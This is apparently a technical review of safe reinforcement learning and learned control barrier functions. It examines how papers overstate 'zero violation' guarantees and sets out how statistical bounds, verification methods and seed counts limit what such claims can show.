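An average-cost limit is equivalent to a hard limit when its threshold, d, is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if the cost is zero with probability one, with or without discounting. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that a zero threshold is the right formulation when any cost means a catastrophe, and that a positive threshold confuses the problem statement with a tuning parameter. However, a policy trained with d = 0 does not necessarily achieve zero cost.

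### The algorithm in the theorem and the algorithm that runs

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) became one of the best-known algorithms for CMDPs. It improves a policy in small updates and tries to keep every intermediate policy within the cost limit. This is difficult mainly because the cost of a new policy cannot be calculated from trajectories collected with the old one, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. CPO instead uses an estimate that is accurate only when the two policies are similar.

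Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that subtracts an allowance for the error in this estimate. If the starting policy satisfies the limit, so does every later one. But the allowance is so large when γ is close to 1 that the updates would be very small. They therefore drop it and instead cap the difference between the old and new policies at κ, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. For this second update they prove

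expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2κ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in the worst state. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, for example, the extra term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The extra term falls below 1 only if ε is less than about 0.0007.

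The program Achiam and colleagues ran is a further approximation. It replaces the reward and cost with linear functions of the network's weights and the divergence with a quadratic one, and estimates all of them from sampled trajectories. If no update satisfies the approximate constraint, the program takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the cost. To add a safety margin, they use a learned model to predict upcoming unsafe states and count its predictions as extra cost. They explain the approximations but prove no bound for the finished program.

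In their abstract, they promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which fairly describes the bound for the second update. But in their discussion of related work, they write that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". That is true only of the first update, which they didn't run, so the sentence is an overclaim, though the paper is otherwise open about its approximations. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, during training or after convergence, in their table of algorithms.

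In the original experiments, which used a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept its cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method often overshot or overcorrected. Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, raise the penalty when the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. Most of the costs reported for these experiments, though, included the safety margin.

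Two years later Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. The table compares each method with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety costs. "Violation" is how far the average cost exceeds the limit, so 0 means the policy meets the limit and 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. "Cost rate" is the frequency of unsafe steps over all of training.

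| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors for CPO's failure to meet the limit and state that their result contradicts the 2017 comparison. They left out the learned predictor that had supplied the safety margin in 2017, so their test was not an exact repeat. That omission probably doesn't fully explain the different results, since CPO was close to the limit in the 2017 experiments even without the margin. Ray and colleagues infer that their tasks were harder. They used only three random seeds and tuned each method by hand.

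The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but earned little reward. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, they kept the constraint cost low but scored only 0.0 and 0.054 of PPO's return. CPO's violation on the same tasks was 1.065, slightly worse than that of the unconstrained algorithm.

*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still cites the 2017 paper for the claim that CPO generally enforces constraints better than primal-dual methods, although the Safety Gym experiments had produced the opposite ranking five years earlier.

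SB-TRPO (Wagner and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap between theory and program, but the paper states it clearly. Wagner and colleagues aim for zero cost, and find that CPO often earns little reward under that limit because its recovery steps don't take the task into account. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For an idealised version with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value. For the practical version, they prove only that a sufficiently small step in the chosen direction lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is non-zero, and their abstract separates the two results. The "hard constraints" in the subtitle are therefore the goal of training, and neither theorem shows that the policy has reached zero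 cost when training stops.

### What "zero constraint violation" means

Some theoretical papers analyse algorithms that learn over T episodes and prove bounds on their regret, which is the total reward they lose while learning, and on their total constraint violation. In this literature, "violation" usually means the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit d, not an event such as a crash. If a crash has a cost of 1 and d = 0.1, a policy that crashes in 10% of episodes has zero constraint violation.

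The total may also hide bad policies. Suppose the limit is crashes in 10% of episodes, and an algorithm alternates between a policy that never crashes and one that crashes in 20% of episodes. If surpluses and shortfalls cancel in the theorem, the violation is zero even though every second policy breaks the limit. In other theorems, only the excess counts, and it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. If it grows like √T, there could be about 100 crashes beyond the permitted number after 10,000 episodes and about 1,000 after a million, although the average excess per episode tends to zero. Chen and colleagues argue for per-episode safety in their 2023 paper, but they prove feasibility only "on average" for their own learning algorithm.

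Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy executed during learning satisfies the constraint, so the guarantee no longer averages over policies. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the main version assumes that the learner already knows a policy strictly within the limit and that policy's costs. The constraint still applies to expected cost, over a whole episode or at a single step.

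Their method also averages over policies. Before each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses either the known safe policy or the newly learned one and follows it to the end. It sets the probabilities so that the mixture meets the limit even under a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the safe policy crashes in 2% of episodes, and the new one might crash in 50%. The algorithm then selects the safe policy with probability 5/6, which gives an overall crash rate of 10%. In the remaining sixth of episodes, the robot may be following a policy that crashes half the time. In the first episode, the alternative to the safe policy chooses its actions uniformly at random. Li and colleagues define all this openly, but someone who read only "zero constraint violation throughout learning" in the abstract could easily expect a robot that never crashes.

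*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. They prove that every policy they run during training satisfies the constraints with high probability, including the slightly altered policies they use to estimate gradients. Training has to start from a policy known to satisfy the constraints with some margin. In their experiments, a primal-dual method repeatedly violated the constraints during training but came closer to the best achievable reward than their method did. The constraint applies to the expected harmlessness score over prompts and responses, so a model can satisfy it and still give some harmful answers.

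### A barrier in the reward and a barrier in the filter

Kim's crowd-navigation study compares training a policy to respect a barrier with enforcing the barrier while the robot moves. A simulated robot that sets its velocity directly had to cross a space with 10 to 20 moving obstacles. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary navigation reward and another with an added penalty for breaking the barrier condition, then tested both with and without the same CBF filter. Each setting had 500 episodes that were not used in training. With 20 obstacles, the results were:

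| Policy | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Barrier-based reward | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary reward, with filter | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Barrier-based reward, with filter | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The barrier-based reward lowered the collision rate by 3.8 percentage points, but this could be chance. If the episodes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 8.5 points. Kim also trained only one policy of each type, so the comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The filter's effect is clearer, since it lowered the ordinary policy's collision rate by 8.6 points, with an interval from about 4 to 13.

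The study supports Kim's argument that a barrier in the reward is no substitute for a barrier in the filter. The filtered robot still collided in about one episode out of ten, however, so the results do not justify calling it safe. Kim attributes these collisions to conflicts between constraints and to the effects of running the filter at intervals, here every tenth of a second.

### The case for soft constraints

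Soft constraints are often the best option because, as Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge, provably safe methods cannot be used where no conformant model exists. A soft method can still learn from experience which actions tend to be unsafe, and this can prevent a lot of harm. In Safety Gym, the two Lagrangian methods reduced the frequency of unsafe steps during training by about three quarters compared with PPO.

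For some requirements, such as Wagner and colleagues' examples of wear and tear and resource use, the designer wants to limit an average. A delivery company may care about the average wear on its robots' motors without needing every journey to stay below a strict limit. Ray and colleagues add that keeping costs separate from rewards makes safety requirements easier to reuse, since a cost for hitting people applies whatever task the robot is doing.

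Soft and hard methods also work well together. Krasowski and colleagues tested provably safe methods on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, and found that training improved when they added a penalty each time the safety mechanism intervened. The policy learned to rely less on the mechanism, which still provided the guarantee.

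## Neural barrier functions checked only at sampled states

For most robots, nobody knows a formula for the barrier function h, so many researchers train a neural network to represent it. A network can represent safe sets of almost any shape, but after training it is only a candidate barrier, because training checks the CBF condition at a finite number of states.

### The training loss

Let

m(x) = sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] + α(h(x)).

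The CBF condition holds at x exactly when m(x) ≥ 0, so m(x) is the margin by which it holds. The researcher samples states that should count as safe, states that are unsafe, and states where the derivative condition should hold. The network then learns to minimise a weighted sum of three averages:

- the average of max(0, −h(x)) over the safe samples
- the average of max(0, h(x) + δ) over the unsafe samples, where δ is a small positive number
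- the average of max(0, −m(x)) over the samples for the derivative condition

Each expression is zero at a sample that meets its condition and otherwise grows with the violation. The supremum in m(x) is easy to compute when every input has fixed limits, because the best input is then at a corner of the allowed set.

The details vary by paper. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and adds a term for the unsafe samples with the highest values of h, whose effect would be diluted in an average over all unsafe samples. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trains a controller and a barrier together, so its derivative term uses the input that the controller picks. Its loss adds up the violations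 at individual samples, so it is zero only if every sample passes.

*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a loss that averages h over the sampled states before taking the maximum with zero. Suppose h is 3 at one starting state and −1 at another. The average is 1, so the loss for safe states is zero, although h wrongly marks the second state as unsafe. A network can therefore reach zero loss while failing at some of its training states.

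A neural barrier function can satisfy the required conditions at every sampled state and still violate them between samples. Zhao and colleagues trained a barrier for a simple car model to zero loss on a grid of 65,536 states, but their verifier failed to prove it valid. The verifier succeeded after they retrained the network to satisfy the derivative condition with a margin of 0.01. The original barrier may still have been valid, because the verifier uses approximations and can fail on a valid barrier.

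In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) trained a barrier function for a pendulum on 100,000 states. When they tested it on a denser set, it violated the derivative condition in several areas. They warn that a network with zero loss may violate the condition almost everywhere.

### The covering argument

Samples can prove something about the states between them if m cannot change too quickly. Suppose that m has Lipschitz constant L, so that |m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region. Suppose also that every state x in the region is within a distance ε of some sample xᵢ, and that m(xᵢ) ≥ Lε at every sample. Then

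m(x) ≥ m(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ Lε − Lε = 0,

so the condition holds at every state in the region. The same argument works for the sign of h on the safe and unsafe sets. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025), in *CPED-NCBFs*, state it as three lemmas, one for each part of the loss.

The difficulty is that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states. If L = 10 and the margin is 0.1, then ε = 0.01. On the region [−1, 1]ⁿ, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so the grid needs 100 points along each axis. That makes 10⁴ points for two states, 10⁸ for four and 10²⁴ for the twelve states of a quadrotor. At a billion points per second, checking the quadrotor's grid would take about 30 million years. With Euclidean distance, a cubic grid in twelve dimensions would need about three million times more points.

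A larger margin would reduce the count, but multiplying h by ten doesn't help when α is linear, because it also multiplies L by ten and leaves ε unchanged. The network needs a larger margin relative to how fast m changes, and MS and colleagues point out that this tends to produce overly cautious safe sets.

L also has to be a proved bound, because an estimate from the steepest slope between pairs of samples can be too low. If m equals 0.1 at every sample on a line, with samples 0.02 apart, the estimate is zero. But if the true constant is 50, m can fall to −0.4 halfway between two samples. A proved bound is derived from the network's weights and the equations of motion, and it has to cover the gradient of h as well as h itself, because the gradient appears in m.

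### Five hundred points and a guarantee

In their abstract, Jin and colleagues promise a policy "guaranteed to be both provably safe and goal-reaching". They train the policy together with a barrier and a second network meant to certify that the system reaches its goal. They acknowledge that low loss doesn't prove either network valid, so they add a verification step based on the covering argument. The rule they state is correct, but in the experiments they check 500 points in each set with a margin of 10⁻⁴ and give no value for L.

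Jin and colleagues' largest example is a drone that flies in a vertical plane, with six state variables, each between −1 and 1. For any 500 points in this region, some state is at least 0.35 from all of them, so a margin of 10⁻⁴ is enough only if the Lipschitz constant L is below about 0.0003. They report that any margin from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 led to the same learned functions, but even a margin of 0.1 would need L to be below 0.3. Under their published policy, the level drone's vertical acceleration changes by about 54 units for each unit of vertical speed, so such a small L is hard to believe.

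The paper also gives enough numbers to test the pendulum directly. If a is the pendulum's angle from its lowest position and v is its angular velocity, the equation of motion is

dv/dt = −10 sin a − 0.1v + u,

and the learned policy is u = 2.012a − 2.1343v. Starting states are those with √(a² + v²) ≤ 2, and unsafe states are those where this quantity is between 2.5 and 3. Consider a pendulum that starts at rest at a = 2, which the paper counts as an allowed start. Solving the equation numerically gives a ≈ 0.85 and v ≈ −2.39 after 0.8 seconds. The quantity is then about 2.54, so the pendulum is in the unsafe set.

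The safety guarantee for this pendulum is false unless the paper misprints the equation or the policy. All the trajectories that Jin and colleagues plot avoid the unsafe set, but a few runs cannot cover every initial state.

The drone fails to meet the other half of the guarantee for a simpler reason. Its policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so the thrust is zero at the goal, where every state variable is zero. Gravity then pulls the drone away from the goal. The abstract therefore overclaims, even though the theorems it relies on are sound. The theorems apply only to certificates that satisfy their conditions everywhere, and checking 500 points didn't establish that.

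### Proofs that cover a whole region

Several methods can prove the condition for every state in a region without a uniform grid. One uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. The researcher asks it for a counterexample, which is a state with h(x) ≥ 0 and m(x) < 0. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the derivative condition holds throughout the claimed set, assuming the solver has no bugs.

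SMT solvers can handle curved activation functions and complicated dynamics, but they quickly slow down as problems grow. Zhao and colleagues used one to check barriers with a single hidden layer of ten neurons, together with controllers that had five. Problems with two state variables took 5 to 15 seconds, and the two problems with three took 22 and 101 minutes. Wang and colleagues tried an SMT solver on a pendulum with two state variables and a 36-neuron barrier, and stopped without a verified network after about 89 minutes of training and checking.

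Branch-and-bound methods instead calculate a lower and an upper bound on m that hold everywhere in a region of states. If the lower bound is 0.1, the whole region passes. If the upper bound is −0.1, the whole region fails, and any state in it with h ≥ 0 is a counterexample. If the bounds are −0.2 and 0.5, the result is inconclusive, so the program splits the region and recalculates the bounds on the smaller parts, where they are tighter. It therefore spends most of its time where m or h is close to zero and can dismiss large regions elsewhere in one step.

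The bounds come from bound propagation. Over a small region, the input to each neuron stays within a known range, and two straight lines can enclose the neuron's activation function over that range. The program passes these linear bounds from layer to layer until it has bounds on h. The derivative condition is harder to check because it contains the product of the gradient of h and the dynamics, and the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound these products with linear functions as well, and replace the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a proved bound on its error.

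The table shows what these methods achieved. The results with the SMT solver iSAT3 are from Zhao and colleagues. Vertovec and colleagues compared their own method with another SMT solver, dReal, on the same networks. The last row is from Wang and colleagues, who ran the verifier during training and added to the training data the states where it could not prove the conditions.

| Method | Problem | Neurons in the barrier's hidden layers | Verification time |
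|---|---|---|---|
| SMT, iSAT3 | two states | 10 | 5–15 s |
| SMT, iSAT3 | three states | 10 | 1,345 s and 6,071 s |
| SMT, dReal | two benchmarks | 64, 64 | 635 s and 1,820 s |
| Bound propagation | same two benchmarks | 64, 64 | 1.7 s and 5.8 s |
| SMT, dReal | larger benchmark | 128, 256, 128 | timed out |
| Bound propagation | same larger benchmark | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s |
| Bound propagation during training | two-state pendulum | 36 | 16 s per check |

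Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two benchmarks that both could finish. The benchmarks of Vertovec and colleagues also include a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables. Their slowest run on any benchmark took 36 minutes and covered about three million regions. They used a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, so better hardware would shorten the runs. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation time of their method grows exponentially, in theory, with the number of state variables. Exact verification is also possible for ReLU networks, whose gradients are constant on each linear piece.

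Wang and colleagues describe their verifier as sound but not complete. A pass proves the barrier valid, but a failure may only mean that the bounds were too loose, whereas failure under an exact method would mean that the barrier is invalid. They bound h, its gradient and the dynamics separately and then combine the worst cases, even if no single state has all three. Their soundness claim also depends on whether they use a proved bound on the dynamics or one based on sampling. They allow both, and with sampling, the verifier could approve an invalid barrier.

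Wang and colleagues also trained a larger barrier, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, for a four-state robot that had to avoid obstacles. They report that the robot never collided in training runs that used this barrier as a filter, but they give verification results only for the pendulum. In their abstract, they promise certification for "a non-linear control-affine system", which accurately describes the pendulum.

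Training can also include the proof, so that every successful run produces a valid barrier. Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, do this with ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. They treat the barrier conditions as hard constraints instead of penalties that can be traded against each other. Their method uses sampled one-step transitions and extends the guarantee to the states between them by assuming that the dynamics are Lipschitz. It applies to discrete-time systems, and they demonstrate it on systems with two state variables.

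### A probability over states

None of these region proofs comes close to handling the twelve state variables of a quadrotor, so some researchers settle for a statistical guarantee. Scenario methods choose a design that satisfies its constraints at randomly sampled states and bound the probability that another random state would violate them. Conformal prediction gives a similar result by checking a finished network on fresh samples. The number of samples needed for a given probability bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes both approaches attractive for complicated robots.

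MS and colleagues combine the two. They train a barrier from expert demonstrations and then draw N new states independently from each of three sets: the safe states, the unsafe states and the states for the derivative condition. Each state x gets a score q(x), which is positive if the condition fails there. They sort the scores and take a high quantile q̂, a value that nearly all the scores stay below. Their theorem states that, with confidence at least 1 − β,

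P(q(x) ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − ε

for a new state x drawn from the same set in the same way. If q̂ is zero or negative, the new state satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, 3,000 samples without a failure are enough for ε = 0.1% at 95% confidence.

This guarantee involves two probabilities. The confidence 1 − β accounts for the chance that the N samples miss the states where the condition fails. The probability 1 − ε applies to the next state drawn, so the condition may still fail on a fraction ε of states. Drawing more samples can reduce ε, but not to zero.

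The fraction also depends on how researchers sample the states. MS and colleagues sample densely near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is sensible for training, but a robot in operation visits states with different frequencies. Their stated aim is a barrier and controller that "guarantee safety across the state space with high probability". Their theorem is weaker because it bounds only the share of sampled states where a condition fails, not the probability that a whole run stays safe.

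Another gap is that the theorem applies to the network whose scores the researcher calculated, but the algorithm that MS and colleagues print can return a different one. If q̂ is positive, the algorithm uses it as an extra margin for another round of training, then returns the retrained network without testing it on new samples. The text, however, describes repeating the process until no score quantile is positive. The theorem's guarantee would cover the returned network only after a final test on fresh states, with no further training.

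### When the rare states are the ones that matter

Even a small unsafe fraction is worrying because the robot doesn't visit states at random. Its controller steers it toward particular states, and a safety filter often holds it near the boundary of the safe set, where h is close to zero and mistakes matter most.

The cart shows how misleading a high percentage can be. Suppose a researcher samples positions from 0 to 10 metres and velocities from −4 to 4 metres per second, and a learned barrier satisfies its conditions everywhere except within 10 centimetres of the wall at speeds below 0.1 metres per second towards it. These bad states make up about 0.0125% of the sampled region, so the researcher would find the barrier valid at about 99.99% of randomly sampled states. But if the policy always accelerates towards the wall, a correct filter slows the cart until it creeps up to the wall, so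 every run reaches the region where the learned barrier fails.

Wang and colleagues used NeuralCLBF, an earlier method without formal verification, to train a pendulum barrier function on a million states. The barrier violated the derivative condition at 0.0013% of the points on a test grid, or 13 in a million. A reader can't tell from this percentage whether the pendulum ever reaches those points.

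*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes two metrics for judging a learned barrier function h. Validity is the fraction of sampled states where h meets the barrier conditions. h must be negative at unsafe states, and wherever h ≥ 0, some action must keep it from falling too fast. Coverage is the fraction of sampled states where h ≥ 0. Researchers need both metrics because a function that is negative everywhere has perfect validity but classifies no state as safe.

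Tan and colleagues derive their barriers from reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each safe step, and the episode ends at a violation. With a discount factor γ = 0.99, the optimal value is 100 at a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and at most 9.6 at a state from which it must fail within ten steps. Subtracting a threshold between these values gives a function that is positive at the safe states and negative at those where the agent must fail within ten steps. Tan and colleagues prove that this function is a valid barrier.

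They also prove this for a learned value function whose error stays below a limit at every state. They call the limit very permissive and give an example in which an error of about 47 is acceptable, but that example allows h to fall by 96% in a single step. Their experiments use a threshold of 50 and allow a fall of only 10%. With these settings, the theorem requires the error to be below about 2.6 at every state, which cannot be confirmed by checking only sampled states.

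The table gives their results, averaged over five training runs, for CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Under both conditions, a state can count as a violation only if h ≥ 0 there, so all the violations lie inside the claimed safe set. The last column is the violating fraction divided by the coverage, which assumes that both metrics use the same sampling region.

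| Network | Return (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Share of claimed safe set that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 493 | 0.476 | 0.767 | 68% |
| Bounded output | 500 | 0.752 | 0.477 | 52% |
| Standard, with extra training on unsafe states | 465 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 67% |

About half of the states that this network classifies as safe fail the barrier conditions, even though its validity is 0.752. The policies earn nearly the same return despite large differences in validity, which supports Tan and colleagues' argument that ordinary reinforcement learning scores cannot reveal a bad barrier. A fourth network, with both modifications, did better on every metric except coverage. Higher validity generally came with lower coverage during training.

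The metrics are useful for comparing networks, but the abstract describes them as metrics for "verifying value functions", and an estimate from samples doesn't prove that a value function is valid. A measured validity of 1 would mean only that no sampled state failed. A more informative report would also give the failure rate inside the claimed safe set, near its boundary, and at the states the closed loop visits most often.

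### A paper that states its limits

In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) study whether a barrier trained for one obstacle can work for any number of obstacles in any arrangement. The network's only input is the robot's state relative to a single obstacle, and the filter applies the network once for each obstacle on the map. One proof in relative coordinates would then cover every map.

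The transfer is valid only if the relative coordinates contain enough information to predict how they will change. Consider an aircraft that can push only along its own upward axis. When it approaches an obstacle from below, it can slow down only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity act. When it approaches from above, gravity pulls it towards the obstacle, and it must brake with its engines. If the coordinates don't include the direction of the obstacle, the barrier can't distinguish these cases. Bhave and Khound prove that a barrier transfers when the coordinates determine their own rate of change. If some information is missing, the barrier must satisfy its condition for every possible value of that information.

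They tested this on a simulated planar aircraft. When the aircraft started below an obstacle and braking could still prevent a crash, it collided in 16 of 65 runs with a barrier that lacked the direction, compared with 5 with a barrier that had it. When it started above the obstacle, where braking is stronger, the two barriers performed about equally.

Their quadrotor results are the clearest example of a failure that random sampling misses. One version of the barrier uses nine coordinates, including the overall speed of rotation but not its direction. Another describes the obstacle, velocity and gravity from the quadrotor's own point of view. Bhave and Khound checked the derivative condition at thousands of states close to the boundary of the safe set:

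| Coordinates | Randomly sampled states that pass | Hover states that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nine coordinates | 99.97% | 69.61% |
| Quadrotor's own frame | 99.98% | 99.06% |

The two barriers look equally good on random states, but the nine-coordinate barrier fails in the hover test, where the quadrotor isn't rotating. When the rotation speed is zero, the barrier's coordinates no longer capture how the motors' torque can help. A random sample almost never includes a state with a rotation speed of exactly zero, yet a quadrotor spends much of its time at or near hover. Bhave and Khound found the problem by analysing the equations to work out which states to check.

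The paper describes its checks of the better barrier's validity as a statistical estimate, "not a proof over the whole domain". For two simpler systems, it uses bound propagation to prove the condition on randomly chosen small boxes of states. On the simplest, a robot with inertia moving in a plane, the share of boxes certified rose from 35% to 99.6% as their sides shrank from 0.1 to 0.00125. Covering the whole region with boxes of the smaller size would take roughly 10¹⁴. For the quadrotor, the paper checks only individual states.

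Bhave and Khound also disclose the limits of their simulated flights. The quadrotor hit no obstacle in 576 runs that started at rest, but an extra safeguard, which they had not certified, took over in 2% to 13% of steps. Without it, five of the 576 runs ended in a collision. They also state that they trained each barrier only once, that the obstacles were stationary spheres, and that they assumed the filter could always satisfy the constraints for all obstacles together. In the abstract, they limit their claim that the barrier is effective to "the reported deployment and fast-start experiments".

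## "Zero violations" reported from simulation

Bhave and Khound's simulated quadrotor flew 576 runs from rest without hitting an obstacle. This result gives an easily calculated upper bound on the controller's failure rate, but it can't show that the controller never fails.

### From clean episodes to a failure rate

Suppose a controller fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. The probability of N clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, 20 clean episodes still happen 12% of the time, so a researcher who has seen only 20 clean episodes can't rule out a 10% failure rate. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05, so

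p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean episodes | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |
| about 3 million | one in a million | one in a million |

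For the 576 quadrotor runs, the bound is about 0.5%. The actual failure rate may well be lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it. A controller that fails once in a thousand episodes has about a 90% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure, which would give it the same record as a controller that never fails.

The exact binomial method also works when there are failures. It finds the largest failure probability p for which k or fewer failures in N episodes would still happen 5% of the time. One failure raises the bound from about 3/N to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. A single crash in 500 episodes rules out a claim of zero violations but raises the bound only from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

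### Five seeds are not 500 tests

The calculation depends on several assumptions, each of which is easy to violate. The episodes must be independent and resemble the conditions of use, and they must all test one fixed policy that was not chosen for its results in those same episodes.

A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator does the same thing every time it starts from the same state. If 500 episodes use only ten starting states, they count as ten tests, and if none has a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 26% instead of 0.6%.

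The bound also applies only to the kind of episode tested. For example, Kim's filter with gain 3 had no violations at a speed limit of 1 m/s but some at 2 m/s.

Reporting only the policy that tested best invalidates the calculation, because a policy can avoid crashing by luck. Suppose a training run saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages, and each one crashes in 3% of episodes. If the researcher tests each checkpoint in its own 100 episodes, there is a 39% chance that at least one never crashes. Reporting only that checkpoint would suggest a failure rate below 2.95%, although the true rate is 3%. The researcher can avoid this error by choosing a checkpoint first and then testing it in new episodes.

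Training is itself random. The random seed determines the network's initial weights and the actions tried during training, so different seeds can produce very different policies. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports a unicycle test with ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. Policies trained with constrained policy optimization were safe in 64% of episodes, but the 95% interval for a typical seed ran from 32.5% to 99.6%. More episodes per seed would hardly have narrowed that interval.

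Five seeds with 100 episodes each are not 500 independent tests of a training method, because all the episodes from one seed test the same policy. Suppose one training run in five produces a policy that crashes in half of its episodes, and the other policies never crash. A newly trained policy then has an average crash rate of 10%. But there is a 33% chance that all five seeds produce good policies, in which case the researcher sees 500 clean episodes and may report an upper bound of 0.6% on the crash rate.

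Those 500 episodes put an upper bound of 0.6% on the average failure rate of the five policies, and of about 3% on the failure rate of any one of them. They test the training method only five times, so as many as 45% of training runs could produce a policy that fails often. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 seeds without a bad policy.

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) handles this problem properly. It compares two methods on a simulated driving task, with three seeds at each of two training lengths and 200 episodes per run. Over 1,200 episodes per method, the new method had a catastrophe rate of 12.7% and the old one 13.2%. The paper calculates its confidence interval from the differences between seeds, notes that the old method did better in two of the six pairs, and concludes that the improvement is not detectable.

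### How a count reaches zero

Researchers also decide what to count, and some choices make zero violations much easier to achieve. For example, a short episode can end before a cart that can no longer stop in time reaches the wall.

Resets can make the average rate of unsafe steps look better. A robot that stays inside a hazard for 50 steps has 50 unsafe steps, but only one if the simulator resets it on contact. If one episode in ten ends in a crash halfway through its 1,000 steps, only about 0.01% of all steps are unsafe, which rounds to 0.0% in a table with one decimal place.

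The task may also hardly test safety, because there are few obstacles or because the robot is passively safe. A robot can also usually avoid violations by not moving. In a navigation test in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025), one combination of controller and filter had no collisions in 500 runs but reached its goal in only 7.8% of them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a much harder test, in which the path the robot has to track is designed to leave the safe set, so a policy can't do the task perfectly without a violation.

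Simulators advance in time steps, and some check for collisions only at the end of each step. A robot moving at 3 m/s with a step of 0.1 seconds travels 30 centimetres between checks, so it can pass through a post 20 centimetres wide without the simulator detecting a collision.

Papers also differ in whether they count failures during training. *CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations only in evaluation runs, with ten episodes after each training update. That is reasonable for a claim about the trained policy, although ten episodes without a violation would only put an upper bound of 26% on a single policy's failure rate. Evaluation counts can't support a claim that the robot learned safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports the running total of violations over the whole training run, with ten seeds.

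Even when a paper counts every failure during training, the total depends on when counting starts. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) count all training failures and report at most one per seed on a pole-balancing task, but they start counting after an initial dataset has been collected. They disclose this and give the competing methods that cannot use the dataset an equally long uncounted start, so the comparison is fair. The total still excludes any failures during data collection.

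Averages can hide failures. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* summarises results across seeds with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters. For one competing method on the quadrotor task, this gives a safety rate of 100%, even though the method failed in about ten of every 10,000 episodes, an overall rate of 99.9%. The paper reports both numbers.

### Three reports of zero

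*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated quadcopter to switch between stabilising controllers as it flies to a hover point. It claims that the system "remains safe for all time, independently of the selected action sequence". The proof gives each controller its own Lyapunov function, a measure of error that falls whenever it is large, so each has its own forward invariant set. The proof doesn't show that any single set is invariant under all the controllers. This matters because switching between controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable.

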